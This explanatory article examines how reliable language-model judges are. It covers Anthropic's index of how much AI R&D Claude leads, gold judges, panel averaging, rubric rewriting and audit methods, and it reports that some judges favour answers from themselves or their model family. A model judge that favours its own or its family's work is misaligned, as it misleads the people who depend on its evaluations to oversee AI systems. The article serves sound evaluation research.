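In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

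Anthropic used its own models as raters when it measured how much of its AI R&D work Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the evidence came from internal records, including Slack messages. iProfesional's *Anthropic midió cuánto trabajo hace Claude y ya llega al 26%* puts the sample at about 15,000 tasks from July, sorted into 542 categories. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

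The theory section's formula for a judge's score can show which rating errors could matter. Suppose Claude actually led 10% of the work, and the raters recognised all of it but also wrongly counted 18% of the rest. The index would then be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.18, or 26%. But the same raters would have reported at least 18% in February, even if Claude had led none of the work then. If they applied the scale the same way in both months, overrating Claude can't explain the rise.

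A growing rating error could explain part of it. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so many tasks may have been close to the line between AL3 and AL4, where mistakes are easiest. Anthropic also couldn't hide the author's name from the raters, because the raters had to decide how much Claude had done. Chae and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to work labelled as their own, although nobody has tested whether this affects ratings of automation.

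Human ratings of a random sample of the tasks would settle much of this. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics, but confidentiality may limit what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the related question of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access and could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check how the conclusions follow from it.

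### Gold judges in research on judges

Research on the biases of model judges often uses model judges as the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of frontier models to check their training judge, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as gold judges to decide which answers were equally good before measuring self-preference. Cost is a strong reason to use model judges. The gold judges scored 2,000 answers for $77.81, while Yang and colleagues estimated that human scores would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

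The two gold judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.658. Averaging them reduces the noise. By a standard formula, the average of two equally reliable scores that correlate at $r$ has a reliability of

$$\frac{2r}{1+r},$$

or about 0.79 here. Reliability in this sense means how closely another pair of similar judges would reproduce the average. If both judges like headings, that shared taste raises their correlation and counts as reliability.

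Human experts are a better check, and they agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of deliberately hard pairs. Yang and colleagues compare this with the 81% to 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench. But MT-Bench's raters picked a winner, whereas these experts decided whether two answers were equally good, so the rate of chance agreement may differ.

The harm from using gold judges depends on the conclusion a study draws. The claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 undervalues its own answers depends directly on the gold scores. A comparison of two prompts on the same pairs is safer because the same gold errors affect both results.

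Yang and colleagues' revised prompt lowered LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference from 0.31 to 0.09. If errors in the gold scores had added 0.10 to both figures, the true values would be 0.21 and −0.01. The reduction would still be 0.22, but as a percentage it would rise from about 70% to slightly more than 100%.

Experiments that swap the order of answers or change a label need no gold judge.

Comparing judges against a gold judge also can't show that one of them is better than the gold judge. Dorner and colleagues found the same problem with models that are better than the judge grading them. The problem matters more as new judges become better than the gold judges used in older studies.

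### What averaging several judges can do

A common response to doubts about a single judge is to use several. Suppose each judge's errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges correlate at $r$. The variance of the average error of $k$ judges is then

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The first term stays, because it comes from errors that the judges share. Here is the typical error of a panel whose members are each off by 10 points (one standard deviation):

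| Correlation between errors | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five judges instead of one removes less than a fifth of the error, and adding more judges hardly helps. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share, so if every judge is 3 points too lenient, their average is also 3 points too lenient.

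Panels can still be worthwhile. Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that a panel of smaller models from different developers matched human judgments better than a single large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. But the same panel could do much worse on a task where its members share a weakness. In the study by Jain and colleagues, more than a quarter of the invalid programming comments got past all 14 judges.

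Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This makes sense when three members of a panel of five are nearly identical, because those three would otherwise decide every majority vote. But two accurate judges will also agree most of the time. To find out whether a correlation comes from shared skill or shared mistakes, someone has to compare the verdicts with correct labels.

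### More consensus without more accuracy

Han and Kim tested whether a panel could improve its own rubric without human help. Their panel consisted of three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5), GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, so rewriting it might make their scores more reliable. The procedure had three steps:

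1. Split each rubric into small criteria and have all five judges apply them to a development sample.
2. Find the criteria on which pairs of judges disagreed most often, and select up to five of them but no more than half of any rubric.
3. Have Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite each selected criterion once, after reading the cases that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons.

As a control, Opus rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. Han and Kim then had the panel score new items from three datasets with human labels: news summaries from SummEval, medical answers from HealthBench and conversations from USR. They recorded their hypotheses and tests before scoring these items, but in their own files rather than an outside registry. The study took 129,770 requests to the judges.

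On SummEval, rewriting the contested criteria made the judges agree more with each other but not with the experts:

| Rubric for news summaries | Agreement among judges (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Contested criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Kendall's tau measures how often the panel and the experts put two summaries in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The 95% interval for the change in tau runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so any improvement was probably very small. A team without human labels would have seen only the rise in alpha and might have concluded that its panel had become more accurate.

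The likely reason is that disagreement shows where a criterion is ambiguous, but not which meaning the experts had in mind. Suppose a criterion says that a summary should contain only important information. One judge might penalise every minor detail, and another only whole sentences about side issues. Rewriting the criterion to specify the strict reading will make the judges agree more with each other, but if the experts used the lenient reading, the panel will agree less with the experts. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to the annotators to decide what those criteria should mean.

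The other two datasets showed no clear gain in either kind of agreement. HealthBench was a weak test, because the procedure rewrote only five of its 34 criteria and these applied to 15% of the items. In all three datasets, the panel agreed slightly less with people after rewrites of the contested criteria than after the control rewrites, but each difference could be due to chance. The editor was a Claude model, like three of the five judges, so it may have chosen readings that those judges already shared.

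### Family preference in panels

The Claude judges agreed with each other more than three small judges from different developers did. On SummEval, the average weighted kappa was 0.71 among the Claude judges and 0.58 in the mixed group. The groups also differ in size and capability, so the shared developer may not explain the higher agreement.

Awuni and colleagues tested more directly whether judges favour models from their own family, using four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge compared its own answers, so any preference for its family was not ordinary self-preference.

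An obvious way to measure family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Support is 1 for a win in both orders, 0 for a loss in both and 0.5 when the two orders contradict each other. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460, a difference of 0.160. But the other judges also liked Qwen's answers. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with the other three judges' support for the same answers:

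| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Family preference | Result of the obvious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | +0.160 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | +0.056 |

The obvious method makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi neutral because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the weakest, but both judges favoured their own families by the same amount. The last column follows from the second because each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2. Llama's preference differs slightly from what the printed figures give because of rounding.

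The average preference for answers from the judge's own family was 6.7 percentage points. It did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on a subset of the answers, so better quality is unlikely to explain it. The human verdicts were fairly noisy, though, with a kappa of 0.48 between the two annotators.

Familiar wording is a more promising explanation. On average, a judge's perplexity was about 2 for answers from its own family and 4 for others. Including this difference in the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. This fits the hypothesis of Wataoka and colleagues, but the evidence is observational, and some family preference remained.

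The 6.7 points may not apply to newer judges. The judges in this study were so sensitive to order that they contradicted themselves on 55% of the pairs, far more than Lukassen and colleagues found with judges from 2026. Each contradiction counted as a tie, which probably hid some family preference.

Averaging the judges' scores dilutes family preference, but how much remains depends on which judges are on the panel. A candidate with one relative among four judges would gain 6.7 / 4, or about 1.7 points. With three relatives among five judges, as a new Claude model would have on Han and Kim's panel, it would gain 4 points. A candidate from a developer with no judge on the panel would gain nothing. Awuni and colleagues found that the panel's composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced between the four families. A balanced panel is fair to those four families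 but still puts a fifth at a disadvantage.

### How to audit a judge

In October 2026, Google published a three-part method for auditing judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises it as follows:

- Check stability by having the judge score the same output several times. Large changes suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
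- Use several judges. One option is to give each criterion to a separate evaluator, and another is to run at least two different models and compare their scores.

The first check takes little effort but, like the swap test, is easy for a poor judge to pass. The second is the most important because it is the only one that compares the judge with something other than a model. According to Lagonsin, Google says that consensus between models can help teams notice deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. A sudden drop in agreement is a useful warning. But Han and Kim's results show why steady or rising agreement should not reassure teams, and a weakness that two judges share will not lower their agreement.

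Judging several criteria at once can also change the verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues describe an answer that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the answer broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when the rule was part of a long set. Judges were almost always more lenient with the full set, and every model became less consistent as the set grew. The inconsistency doesn't show which verdict is right, but a team that changes the number of rules in its prompt should expect its pass rate to change.

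Google's earlier guide, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, tells developers to revise the judge's prompt until its verdicts consistently match human labels, and then to test it on new inputs. This test is essential because repeated revision can fit the prompt to the quirks of one sample.

The number of people who should label each item depends on the purpose of the labels. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* covers a study in which researchers from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated thousands of ways to divide a labelling budget. About 1,000 labels were often enough if divided well. Labelling many items with a few people each worked best for comparing models by majority vote. Capturing the range of human opinion took more than ten people per item.

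Tools can automate part of an audit, such as the one Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) published through the research organisation RAND in *Judge Reliability Harness*. They also note that simple rubric-based judges have matched or outperformed more complex methods in several fields, so a more complex judge is not necessarily safer.

When experts are scarce, a team can at least rule out the worst judges before asking for their help. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tried this with a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students. They fine-tuned two small models on synthetic examples and had five judges, three run locally and two commercial, score the results on seven measures. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared the local judges with the commercial ones, tested whether judges favored models from their own family, and checked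 whether the choice between the two fine-tuned models depended on the judge.

The screening found that some of one model's answers had been cut off, which partly explained its lower scores. One commercial judge also flagged hallucinations that no other judge flagged. Without an expert, it is impossible to tell whether that judge was wrong or the others missed them.

Two of the local judges passed the comparison with the commercial judges. To pass on a measure, a local judge needed a correlation with the commercial judges that was statistically indistinguishable from the commercial judges' correlation with each other. DeShong and colleagues point out that passing is not evidence that the judges are equivalent. A smaller sample also makes it easier to pass, because it gives wider confidence intervals.

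They describe their results as preliminary and the screening as a way to save experts' time. In the final stage of their plan, which has not yet taken place, dental hygiene experts would grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores. A judge would pass if it agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.
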